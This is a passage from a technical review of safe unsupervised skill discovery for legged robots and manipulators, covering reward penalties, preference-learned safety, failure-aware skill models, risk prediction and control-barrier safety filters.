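*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also found that dividing the state helps, this time on the Unitree A1. When a single DIAYN discriminator received the velocities, tilt and joint angles together, most skills stood still in different poses, and the skills covered 22% of the range of velocities and tilts. Coverage was 50% when the discriminator did not receive the joint angles, and 59% with three separate discriminators. Cui and colleagues relied on fixed penalties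 for safety and did not report how often the robot fell or hit something.

### The full reward

At each step, the ANYmal-D earns

r = Σᵢ λᵢ · rᵢ(sⁱ, zⁱ) + λ_style · r_style(s, a) + r_fixed(s, a)

Here rᵢ is the METRA or DIAYN reward for variable i. The weights λ are never negative, and their squares add up to 1. With two variables and the style reward, equal weights are 0.58 each, and raising λ_style to 0.9 leaves 0.31 for each variable.

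During training, the method draws new weights and a new skill label several times per episode. The policy receives both as input, so an operator can set them by hand after training. Drawing new labels mid-episode also helps the robot chain skills. When Cathomen and colleagues kept one label for a whole episode, the robot tended to keep performing its first skill and not respond to later label changes.

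The weights are meant to settle conflicts, since a robot can't walk forward and stand still at once. When Cathomen and colleagues tested them with four DIAYN variables, the weights made the skills much easier to recognise. But they made hardly any difference when the researchers divided the ground into four quadrants, each with its own METRA reward, so that the robot could be in only one at a time. The researchers suspect this is because the models behind the skill rewards still learn from all the data, including steps on which their own variable had almost no weight.

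The style reward trains the robot to default to a stable posture, standing still and level with its body 0.55 metres above the ground. It penalises departures from that posture, joint torque and acceleration, and large or jerky actions. It also subtracts 30 points for each thigh, shank (lower leg) or base (main body) that touches something, compared with 0.1 points for standing 10 centimetres too low. The method then rescales the total to bring it closer in size to the skill rewards.

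The fixed penalties apply to every skill, whatever the weights. They cover joint torque, speed and angle, and include 5,000 points for turning upside down. The robot loses 15 points for each newton-metre of torque above 75% of a joint's limit, and 30 for each one above the full limit. The penalty for joint speed reaches its maximum of 10 points at 1 radian per second over the limit, so exceeding the limit by 5 radians per second is penalised no more than exceeding it by 1. A large enough skill reward can outweigh any of these penalties, so the robot can still break the limits. Explicit constraints would at least let the designer state each limit in physical units, an advantage that *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes in earlier work on legged robots.

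The contact penalty is in the style reward rather than among the fixed penalties, which seems a mistake for a safety term. An operator who lowers λ_style to get more of some other skill selects behaviour the robot learned under a weaker contact penalty. At λ_style = 0.1, the penalty for a thigh touching the ground is a tenth of its value at λ_style = 1, and at λ_style = 0 there is no penalty.

### Matching a requested speed

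Because METRA rewards distance, it pushes every skill towards top speed. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, removed that push by asking the robot to match a distance instead of maximising it. Their reward is

r = 1 / (1 + σ · ‖N(φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) − z‖²)

where N is the number of steps in an episode and σ sets how quickly the reward falls off. The label z now has a length as well as a direction, and a short z asks for slow movement.

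Cathomen and colleagues adopted this reward for their METRA variables, without the factor N and with σ = 10. Suppose the label specifies a movement of 0.2 per step. A robot that moves by 0.2 earns 1, and a robot that moves by 1 earns only 0.14. Under METRA's own reward, they would earn 0.04 and 0.2, so the faster robot would earn five times as much. The matching reward is hard to learn from at first because the robot rarely moves in the specified direction. Training therefore begins with METRA's reward and gradually switches to the matching reward as the direction improves.

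In Atanassov and colleagues' simulations, almost all the LSD and METRA skills were fast, while the matching skills ranged much more evenly from slow to fast. This mattered when the robot had to walk to a given point. With METRA it overshot the target several times and eventually fell over, whereas with the matching reward it slowed down and stopped. A real ANYmal using the matching skills walked to two targets in succession and stopped at each.

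However, matching a distance does not limit speed. The side condition on φ allows a large real movement to count as a small one, but not the reverse. Atanassov and colleagues point out that every skill could therefore travel a long way and still satisfy the condition. In practice this didn't happen, which they attribute to their additional penalties on energy use and jerky movement.

### Contacts with and without the style reward

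Cathomen and colleagues trained the robot five times with the style reward and five times with its weight at zero, using METRA for position and DIAYN for turning speed. They recorded the percentage of steps on which each part of the body touched something it shouldn't.

| Body part | Without style reward | With style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thigh | 4.04 ± 0.06 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| Shank | 0.75 ± 0.23 | 0.12 ± 0.07 |
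| Base | 0.46 ± 0.37 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The reductions are large, and for the thighs the spread is tiny. Without the style reward, base contacts varied a lot between runs. The zero for the base is rounded, so the actual rate is below one step in 20,000. At 50 steps per second, a shank contact rate of 0.12% is still about two steps in every 30-second episode.

Setting the style weight to zero also removed the only penalty on contacts. The experiment therefore shows that penalising contacts reduces them, but it can't separate that effect from any benefit of having a fallback posture.

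The style reward also improved performance on the skills themselves. The score for moving in the requested direction rose from 0.27 to 0.68, and the score for recognisable turning speeds rose from 0.56 to 0.72. An experiment by Atanassov and colleagues suggests why. With the skill reward alone, their simulated ANYmal fell down and rolled around on the ground, and it explored very little because a fallen ANYmal has great difficulty getting up. When they ended the episode as soon as the body touched the ground, the robot learned to walk well without any other safety term. Kim and colleagues' two-armed robot had also learned its tasks faster with safe skills, and in both cases some of the unsafe behaviour was useless as well.

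### Navigation with the finished skills

In the downstream task, the simulated robot had 30 seconds to cross rough ground to a random point up to 15 metres away and face a given direction. A second policy learned which skills to use. For comparison, Cathomen and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on top of a walking controller trained with a hand-designed reward for following velocity commands. They also trained one policy to control the joints directly. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended in each way.

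| Controller | Reached the goal | Base collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed walking reward | 87.1 ± 42.7 | 5.2 ± 3.1 | 7.8 ± 11.1 |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning speed | 79.7 ± 42.4 | 1.2 ± 1.4 | 19.1 ± 18.5 |
| One METRA reward | 30.0 ± 23.4 | 37.8 ± 53.2 | 32.2 ± 3.7 |
| Separate METRA rewards | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 59.3 ± 10.3 | 31.7 ± 3.2 |
| Separate DIAYN rewards | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 96.0 ± 0.4 |
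| One DIAYN reward | 3.4 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 96.6 ± 0.0 |
| Direct control of the joints | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 10.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The mixed skills came close to the hand-designed controller and had fewer collisions (1.2% against 5.2%). The paper does not define the spreads in this table, so it is unclear how firm the comparison is. They can't all be standard deviations of success rates across runs, because the table gives a spread of 42.7 points for a mean of 87.1%. Rates between 0 and 100% with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 34 points. If the collision spreads do measure variation between runs, the difference in collisions is suggestive but not conclusive.

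A low collision rate also means little without a high success rate. The robot with DIAYN skills almost never collided because it hardly went anywhere, much like the SafeLife agents that avoided damage by doing nothing. The robot ran out of time more often with the mixed skills than with the hand-designed controller, so it may have collided less often partly because it moved less.

The METRA results are more worrying because 59% of trials with separate METRA rewards ended in a collision, even though all the skill-learning methods in the table had a style reward and fixed penalties. Penalties during skill training don't ensure that a second policy will use the skills safely, so a designer has to measure safety again on the downstream task.

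All these numbers come from simulation. On the real ANYmal-D, an operator commanded skills by hand, and the robot walked, turned, crouched and leaned, sometimes in combination. This shows that the skills transfer to hardware, but it gives no rate of falls or contacts.

### Pushing a box too hard

Cathomen and colleagues also wanted the robot to learn to move objects, so they added a 10-kilogram box, half a metre on each side. At first they treated the box's pose as one more state variable with its own skill reward, but the robot rarely touched the box, so it got almost no reward to learn from. They then tried two exploration bonuses. A bonus for unfamiliar states faded before the robot had discovered the box. A bonus for states where several value estimates differed stayed high but produced only aimless behaviour.

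Cathomen and colleagues next froze a set of trained walking skills and trained a second policy to choose among them, with a METRA reward on the box's position. This time the robot learned to push the box, but by running into it, with forceful collisions that the researchers call unsafe for a real robot. The robot had learned its walking skills in a world without boxes, so they did not include a gentle push.

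The reward gave the robot no reason to be gentle either, because it depended only on how the box's position changed, not on the force that moved it. If the box has to slide half a metre and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, a slow, steady push needs about 49 newtons. A single blow has to start the box moving at about 2.2 metres per second, which takes an average force of roughly 440 newtons if the contact lasts a twentieth of a second. Both move the box to the same place and earn the same total reward, but the blow is quicker, so the robot has time to hit the box again and earn more. Kim and colleagues' limit of 100 newtons on contact forces would have allowed the push and ruled out the blow.

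*Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes the same gap in ordinary robot control, where objectives for following a position or velocity don't include the forces on the robot. The fixed penalties on the ANYmal-D don't address this because they apply to the joints, and a heavy robot's momentum can make it hit a box hard while every joint stays within its limits. A matching reward on the box might help a little, because it favours steady movement at the requested speed over a jolt followed by a stop, but a designer who cares about force still needs to measure and limit it.

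Later work on pushing has mostly solved the problem of finding the object. Tolomei, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm to move chairs, using a task reward and an extra reward for bringing the arm to a likely contact point. They reduced the extra reward as training went on. The robot never succeeded without the extra reward, but with it succeeded in 94% of simulated trials and in 40 of 58 trials with real furniture. The real robot failed mainly because abrupt turning led to aggressive movements that tipped the furniture over.

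Temesgen, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for reaching in *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families*. In simulation, their robot brought 77% of boxes and 90% of cylinders to the goal. Their first version often kept pushing after the object had arrived, so they added a separate training stage to teach it to stop. This raised the success rate over all test conditions from 61% to 70%, but the robot knocked over more objects of unfamiliar shapes. Their reward slightly penalises touching things with any part other than the tip of the arm. Neither paper's reward has a term for how hard the tip presses.

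Robots can be trained with force limits, though. The humanoid robot in *GentleHumanoid* (2025) learned with adjustable limits and kept its contact forces within them in different postures. Nobody seems to have added such limits to a skill reward for moving objects.

### Obstacles the reward left out

The robot did no better with obstacles. Cathomen and colleagues again trained a second policy on top of fixed walking skills, this time with a METRA reward on the robot's own position, in an area with randomly placed obstacles. The policy received distance readings, so it had enough information to steer around the obstacles. It learned to cover the area but struggled to avoid them. Cathomen and colleagues think this was because it got no reward for avoiding them. METRA discourages a collision only as far as it slows the robot down, and glancing off a wall may take less time than going round it.

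Cathomen and colleagues say the method still needs hard safety guarantees. It also relies on the user to choose the variables, the skill rewards and the safety terms. To prevent these collisions with a penalty, the user would have had to think of obstacles before training.

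## Safety limits learned from people and recorded data

Kim and colleagues, Grillotti and colleagues, and Cathomen and colleagues defined what was unsafe before training began. An agent can instead learn this from people who watch it practise, or from recordings of behaviour that went well and badly. Learning this way can reveal dangers that nobody listed, but it only estimates what is unsafe, and the agent may still accept some estimated danger in exchange for other rewards.

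### Comparing pairs of behaviours

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. Nobody wants water delivered that way, but few designers would think to forbid it. In the paper's method, HaSD, people judge the behaviour as the robot learns.

1. The agent first practises with LSD's skill reward alone, because its earliest behaviour is too aimless to be worth judging.
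2. At intervals, a person looks at pairs of short segments of behaviour, each 25 or 50 steps long, and picks the better one in each pair.
3. A neural network learns a reward r̂(s, a) that fits these choices.
4. The agent goes on practising with the two rewards added together.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores:

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

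where R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of the two segments. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first segment 73% of the time. Training minimises −log P of the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the network more.

The full reward is

r = r_LSD + α · r̂(s, a)

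where r_LSD is LSD's reward for the step and α is 0.2 in the main experiments. Suppose the learned reward is lower by 1 for each step in a hazardous area. The agent then loses 0.2 per step there, so if cutting through the hazard earns an extra 0.3 of skill reward per step, it will cut through.

### Tests in rooms with hazards

These experiments used formulas in place of nearly all the people. Hussonnois and colleagues wrote a reward function for each environment and used it to simulate people's comparisons. This makes the experiments repeatable, but it means they tested the method on limits somebody had already written down.

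In the first environment, the agent moved around a circular room with four hazardous areas. The formula rewarded distance from the starting point and the length of each step, and subtracted 1 for each step in a hazard. Even the simulated person would therefore accept some steps in a hazard in exchange for distance. For example, staying 0.1 units further out for a 25-step segment added 2.5, more than the 2 lost for two steps in a hazard.

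LSD's skills covered the whole room without avoiding the hazards, while HaSD's covered most of the safe parts and largely avoided the hazards. Hussonnois and colleagues also tested SMERL, which maximises the preference reward first and only then makes its skills diverse. It avoided hazards slightly better than HaSD but covered much less of the room. Their earlier method, CDP, used preferences only to choose where skills should end, so its skills reached safe places but sometimes crossed hazards on the way. A penalty that compares only endpoints similarly misses damage done along the way.

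In the downstream task, a second policy chose among the finished skills to reach random goals. It had no information about the hazards. The table shows averages over nine training runs.

| Skills | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL, true formula | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL, learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD cut the hazard cost by 44% with almost no loss of success, so the skills retained some of what they had learned from the preferences. But if each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, as in the formula, the agent still spent six or seven steps in hazards per trip on average. This may be partly because the second policy switched skills at every step, so it could follow paths that no single skill would have followed in training.

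The second set of tests used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots and tasks for safe reinforcement learning. With a simple point robot and a racing car, the results in a room with hazards were similar to those in the first test. With an ordinary car and two four-legged robots, LSD failed to learn useful skills, and the robots mostly avoided hazards because they hardly moved. For these robots, HaSD had to rely mostly on the preference reward to encourage exploration.

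The amount of feedback mattered a lot. Hussonnois and colleagues tried 40, 400, 1,400 and unlimited comparisons in the circular room, and with 40 the skills avoided hazards no better than LSD's. The researchers also trained a version that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the trade-off later without giving more feedback. Like Cathomen and colleagues' adjustable style weight, this lets an operator turn safety down, and at α = 0 the skills were much like LSD's.

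In the one trial with human judgements, the researchers themselves compared still pictures of paths, making 1,400 comparisons in an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to simulate a person during training. The results were similar to those with the original formula, but noisier. This is encouraging for a flat room with visible hazards, but people would need longer to judge whether a robot arm is handling a glass too roughly, and they could disagree more.

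### Labels instead of comparisons

A comparison gives one bit of information and becomes less useful as the agent learns more kinds of behaviour. If one segment shows running and the other jumping, the better one depends on which behaviour the agent is supposed to be practising. A follow-up, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), uses labels instead. The person names the behaviour in a single segment or marks it "irrelevant". Each skill is assigned one of the named behaviours and earns more reward the more confidently a learned classifier recognises that behaviour.

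They proved that the share of informative labels stays the same as the number of behaviours grows, while the share of informative comparisons falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number. For example, suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over the wanted behaviours. With four wanted behaviours, half the labels name one of them, but only about 11% of comparisons are informative about the behaviour in question. With 16, half the labels are still informative, but only 3% of comparisons are.

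In one experiment, an agent had to learn to travel to several separate sectors of a room. HaSD began to miss sectors when there were four, while the new method covered up to 16 fairly evenly. On four simulated walking and running robots, the new method usually learned downstream tasks better than earlier methods. Its randomly chosen skills also did better than those of ComSD, which uses no human feedback, even when the new method had only 40 labels.

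Most of these labels were simulated too. The researchers gave 400 real ones in about 20 minutes, and 30% of them disagreed with the simulated labels, mainly because the researchers often accepted a path that ended just outside its target sector, while the formula rejected it. The skills still looked much the same, and in a separate test 10% wrong labels did little harm. Such leniency is harmless when judging whether a robot went north-east, but near the edge of a hazard it would teach the agent the wrong boundary.

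The follow-up did not measure hazard costs. Its "irrelevant" label covers both useless and dangerous behaviour, so lying motionless and falling downstairs get the same label.

### What a learned preference can cover

People's preferences could cover side effects that nobody listed. If people compare a segment in which a robot breaks a vase with one in which it walks round the vase, most will choose the second, even if nobody has mentioned vases. The robot's state still has to include the vase, or the network can't link the choice to the breakage.

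A more awkward problem is that HaSD's learned reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas a side effect is a change from an earlier state. To teach the agent to walk in an L shape, Hussonnois and colleagues had to add its recent positions to the state. Without such a memory, the network could learn to penalise a broken vase, but it would then penalise every skill that runs after the breakage, including those that did not cause it. However, it would also encourage a skill to close a cupboard that an earlier skill had left open, whereas a focused penalty discourages closing it.

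No experiment has tested any of this. In the only HaSD environment with a movable object, the simulated person preferred skills that pushed a box as far as possible.

Hard limits are more difficult to learn from comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two segments' total scores. Adding 10 to both totals leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores can't be used to locate the point where behaviour becomes unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) therefore also ask people whether each recorded episode was safe, and fix the boundary at an estimated cost of zero.

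They also found that a model trained on rankings tends to underestimate the very high costs of a few episodes, which arise because one accident often leads to others. Suppose nine episodes cost 1 each and a tenth costs 50, with a limit of 5 on the average. The true average is 5.9, which breaks the limit. A model that ranks all ten correctly but estimates the worst at 10 gives an average of 1.9, so the agent appears safe. Li and colleagues reduce this error by training the model to score unsafe episodes above some margin δ instead of just above zero. Even with perfect estimates, their method constrains only the expected cost and does not impose a hard limit.

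In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied feedback from people who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. They proved that a single learned reward will rank every safe episode above every unsafe one if the shared penalty for an unsafe step is more than 2L times the largest personal reward per step, where L is the number of steps. HaSD's circular room has 25 steps and a penalty of 1, so personal rewards would have to stay below 0.02 per step. The distance rewards there were much larger, so the guarantee does not apply.

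Lin and Brown also proved that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks everything as that group would. When they gave a majority ten times as much data as the others, the reward still favoured safe behaviour, but it also favoured the majority's preferred speed or direction. Adding such a reward to a new task's reward can therefore pull the agent towards a different task, and the result depends heavily on the weight given to the learned reward. They instead learn skills from the preferences and let a second policy choose among them using only the task reward. In simulation this greatly reduced safety costs, much as focused skills had protected the plants in ForageWorld.

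### Why recordings need failures

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) showed in *SAFER* that skills learned only from recordings of safe, successful behaviour can still be unsafe. Methods that learn skills this way train a generative model to assign high probability to the recorded actions. Because the recordings contain no unsafe actions, nothing in training makes such actions unlikely, and generative models often assign high probability to data unlike their training data. When Slack and colleagues tested PARROT, an earlier method of this kind, it assigned high probability to many unsafe actions.

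SAFER also trains on the failures. Leaving out a term that keeps training stable, it maximises

log p(safe action | s, c) − λ · log p(unsafe action | s, c)

Here c is a "safety variable" that a second network infers from recent states, so the model can account for things such as an object that has gone out of view. A new policy then learns each task by choosing inputs to the trained model, which turns them into actions. SAFER calls these inputs skills, although each one lasts a single step.

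In tests modelled on the game Operation, a simulated robot arm had to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. Slack and colleagues recorded a million steps across 40 such tasks, then trained policies for 50,000 steps on each of six harder ones.

| Task | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 21% | 6,332 | 610 |
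| 2 | 13% | 87% | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 16% | 28% | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 34% | 54% | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 6% | 83% | 932 | 7 |

SAFER did better on every task, but its safety benefit ranged from very large to negligible. On task 5, the arm still touched the container on 3.4% of steps.

Slack and colleagues also prove that restricting the model's inputs to a small enough range makes every action safe. The proof assumes that a safe action always exists and that the trained model already rates every safe action as far more likely than every unsafe one, which is most of what a designer would want to establish. In the experiments, they chose a range that allowed up to 15% unsafe actions because the arm couldn't do the task with a much tighter one.

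### Predicting a skill's risk

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) estimates the danger of a whole skill before the agent runs it. The method, Safe Skill Planning, first learns ten-step skills from demonstrations. It then trains a model to predict the probability that running skill z in state s will lead to a violation.

Demonstrations contain few violations, and a segment without one may have been a near miss. Zhang and Guo therefore mark a state and skill as unsafe if a violation followed within ten steps, and leave all other pairs unlabelled instead of calling them safe. The predictor minimises

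λ · L₁(U) + max( 0, L₀(N) − λ · L₀(U) )

where U is the set of known unsafe pairs, N is the unlabelled set and λ is the estimated share of unsafe pairs overall. L₁ is the predictor's average error if every pair in a set is unsafe, and L₀ is its error if every pair is safe. The second term starts by treating unlabelled pairs as safe, then subtracts an estimate of the error due to unsafe pairs hidden among them.

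To choose a skill, the agent samples 512 candidates around its policy's outputs and keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk. It then samples another 512 around these and repeats the selection. After six rounds, it draws one skill and runs it. The policy learns from the rewards, and the risk predictor keeps learning from new violations.

Zhang and Guo tested this on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or hitting the head on the ground. They scored each agent by dividing its average reward per step by its total violations over a million training steps, then multiplying by 1,000. An agent that earned 3 per step and had 300 violations would score 10.

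| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Skill Planning | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 0.72 ± 0.34 |
| Recovery RL | 13.1 ± 13.2 | 146.3 ± 22.0 | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
| SMBPO | 28.7 ± 16.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
| CPQ | 11.8 ± 2.2 | 92.3 ± 44.7 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

The new method has the highest average score on three robots, although its lead on the humanoid is negligible and many of the spreads overlap. The score can also rise through reward alone. On the cheetah, hopper and humanoid, violations were about as frequent as with the next-best method, excluding CPQ, which had the fewest violations but learned little. Removing the risk predictor made results on the ant and hopper much worse, so the predictions do help. The demonstrations weren't free of violations, since they came from an SMBPO agent that had already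 trained for ten million steps.

The planner has no risk threshold above which it stops, so if every candidate is dangerous, it still runs one that looks less dangerous than the rest. A fixed limit enforced at run time could make the robot stop instead. Because the planner's window is ten steps, a skill that leaves a car unable to avoid a crash 15 steps later does not count as a known unsafe example, and by the next decision there may be no safe skill left.

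Performance also depends on the amount of data. With a tenth of the demonstrations, Safe Skill Planning's score fell from 23.5 to 10.1 on the ant and from 8.9 to 4.9 on the hopper. Too little data can also make an agent too cautious to complete its task. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, trained an agent to steer around a block using a safe region estimated from recordings. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it never reached the goal. Each failure shrank the estimated region, until every move looked unsafe and the agent stayed at its starting point. Discarding recent episodes when the agent had done badly prevented this, and 25 demonstrations were then enough.

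Quessy and colleagues also used a skill-learning method based on DIAYN to produce the recordings. These include deliberate violations that mark where the safe region ends, so skills that crash in many different ways provide useful data when run in a simulator.

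## Filters that correct a skill's actions at every step

A safety filter can enforce the fixed limit that Zhang and Guo's planner lacks. It checks each of the skill's actions before it reaches the motors. If the action keeps the agent inside the safe region, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a safe action, often the one closest to the original.

Because the filter checks actions, it works with any skill, including one that has just begun training. It can therefore prevent violations during training, when a learned safety critic is least accurate. But an error in the safe region, the model of how the robot responds to actions, or the sensor readings can let an unsafe action through.

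### A gripper near the edge of a table

Suppose a gripper is d metres from the edge of a table and moves towards it at speed v. The hard limit is d ≥ 0. A common way to enforce such a limit is a control barrier function b, which is zero or positive wherever the limit holds. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, give the general condition, which in its simplest form is

(rate of change of b) + α · b ≥ 0

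where α is a positive constant. The value of b may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to level off as it nears zero. For the gripper, take b = d. The distance shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes −v + αd ≥ 0, or

v ≤ αd

With α = 1 per second, the filter lets a skill move the gripper towards the edge at 0.3 m/s when it is half a metre away, but slows it to 0.1 m/s at 0.1 metres. If the skill also moves the gripper along the edge at 0.2 m/s, the filter leaves that speed unchanged, because the closest safe action differs only in the speed towards the edge.

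Even if the skill pushes towards the edge the whole time, the distance after t seconds is at least d₀e^(−αt), where d₀ is the starting distance. A gripper that starts 10 centimetres from the edge is still at least 3.7 centimetres away after one second and 1.4 after two, and it never reaches the edge. It also never reaches the edge if a computer updates the speed only every 0.05 seconds, because it then covers at most 5% of the remaining distance per update.

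The derivation assumes that the filter receives the true distance. If the sensor reads 2 centimetres too far, the gripper can end up almost 2 centimetres past the edge. The derivation also assumes that nothing else moves the gripper. If a disturbance could add up to 0.03 m/s, the filter has to subtract that from the limit and allow only 0.07 m/s at 0.1 metres. Designers can handle both sensor error and disturbances with a margin, provided they know how large each can get.

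A heavy arm also can't change speed instantly, for the same reason that a car needs a stopping distance. If the skill controls acceleration a towards the edge, the filter has to apply the barrier condition again, this time to αd − v. The result is

a ≤ α²d − 2αv

At 0.1 metres and 0.1 m/s, with α = 1, the arm has to decelerate at 0.1 m/s² or more. If the motors are too weak for that, no safe action is available, and the designer needs a smaller α so that the arm slows down earlier.

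### Training a skill behind a filter

A policy that has no information about the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. The robot can then end up switching back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's, which would probably make it worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference, addresses this problem. It proves that a policy can train as if an ideal filter were part of its surroundings and, in the long run, still reach the same return as the best policy designed with the safety limits in mind.

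Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem makes four assumptions:

- The safe region contains at least one state, and every training episode starts inside it.
- The dynamics and the reward function do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The filter always outputs an action that is certain to keep the agent in the safe region.
- The filter never changes an action that is already safe in this sense.

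Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe region during training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges with the filter, as long as it still explores enough. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best return possible with the filter, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

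The proof, which appears in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, compares two equations for the best achievable value V of a state. Behind the filter φ, the equation is

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(next state)] }

The equation for the best safe policy has no φ and takes the maximum over safe actions only. The filter φ outputs only safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged. So as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, and the two maxima are equal. Since γ is below 1, each equation has a single solution, so the best values are equal too.

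Suppose two safe actions are worth 5 and 3, and an unsafe action would be worth 8 if the agent could take it. If the filter replaces the unsafe action with the one worth 3, the agent's best choice is still the action worth 5. If the filter replaces it with the action worth 5, proposing the unsafe action is also worth 5, and the agent may well learn to propose it every time. This does no harm while the filter is running, but the policy would be unsafe without it, so a skill trained with a filter has to keep it.

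The gripper filter doesn't satisfy the fourth assumption. At 0.1 metres it blocks a speed of 0.3 m/s, although a gripper that can stop instantly could safely move at that speed for a little longer. A skill that uses this filter may therefore stay slower than the best safe skill. A larger α reduces this slowdown but leaves less room for errors in the model.

### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Exact methods for computing a safe region work for at most about six continuous variables, but the car received 72 sensor readings in one task and 40 in the other. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and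 an estimate of how safe each state is.

They built two filters from these. A value-based filter checked the learned estimate directly. A rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop safely. Since a stopped car stays safe, a successful simulation proves the action is safe, even if the fallback policy is imperfect.

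The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The value-based filter allowed some because its estimate was approximate, but it allowed fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization or an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of these alternatives. On the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster and reached higher returns, probably because high speeds near the wall lead to many crashes without the filter.

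These results support the theorem, but the figure of zero applies only to training the task policy. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in simulation, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for each task policy, and presumably crashed many times while it learned. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator that matches the real machine and a state in which the machine can safely rest. Stopping provides such a state for a car, but not for a walking robot in mid-stride.

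Building the filter is easier to justify for a collection of skills. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter works for any number of task policies as long as the dynamics and the limits stay the same. It also keeps chains of skills safe, because every skill ends inside the safe region and the filter keeps checking the next one. In the earlier example, where the car chooses a gentle stop 12 metres from a wall, the filter would let it brake gently for 4 metres and then take over with full braking.

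The optimality result does not carry over as directly, because the theorem assumes a fixed reward and skill rewards such as those of VIC and DIAYN change as the discriminator learns. Nobody has proved that filtered skills end up as diverse as the best safe ones. The safety result still holds, since it applies to any sequence of policies.

### When different actions have the same result

The theorem describes where training ends up, and says nothing about how long that takes. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied the learning process itself. Their filter replaces an unsafe action a with the solution of

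minimise ½‖ã − a‖² over all safe actions ã

They assume that the safe actions form a convex set (one without dents or holes), so there is always exactly one closest point.

A designer can treat this filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the environment version, the agent learns the value of the action it proposed and sees the filter's effect only in the results. In the policy version, the filter is the last layer of the policy network, and training computes how a small change in the proposed action would change the filtered one. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable value is the same in both versions. For algorithms that sample actions from a probability distribution and learn only the values of states, the training updates are also identical.

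The two versions differ for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. This is because the filter turns many proposed actions into the same one, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. At 0.1 metres from the edge, the gripper filter reduces proposed speeds of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 m/s to 0.1 m/s. Suppose the best speed is 0.05 m/s because the gripper is carrying something fragile. A policy that proposes 0.3 m/s would get the same reward for proposing 0.29 m/s, so the reward gives no indication that slower would be better.

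If the filter is part of the environment, a perfectly learned value function is flat across all these requests. In practice, the learned function is imperfect and usually has some slope, which may be enough to change the policy. If the filter is part of the policy, the gradient passes through the filtered speed, min(v, 0.1), whose derivative is zero whenever v is above 0.1. The policy then gets no signal to lower its request, however accurate the value function is.

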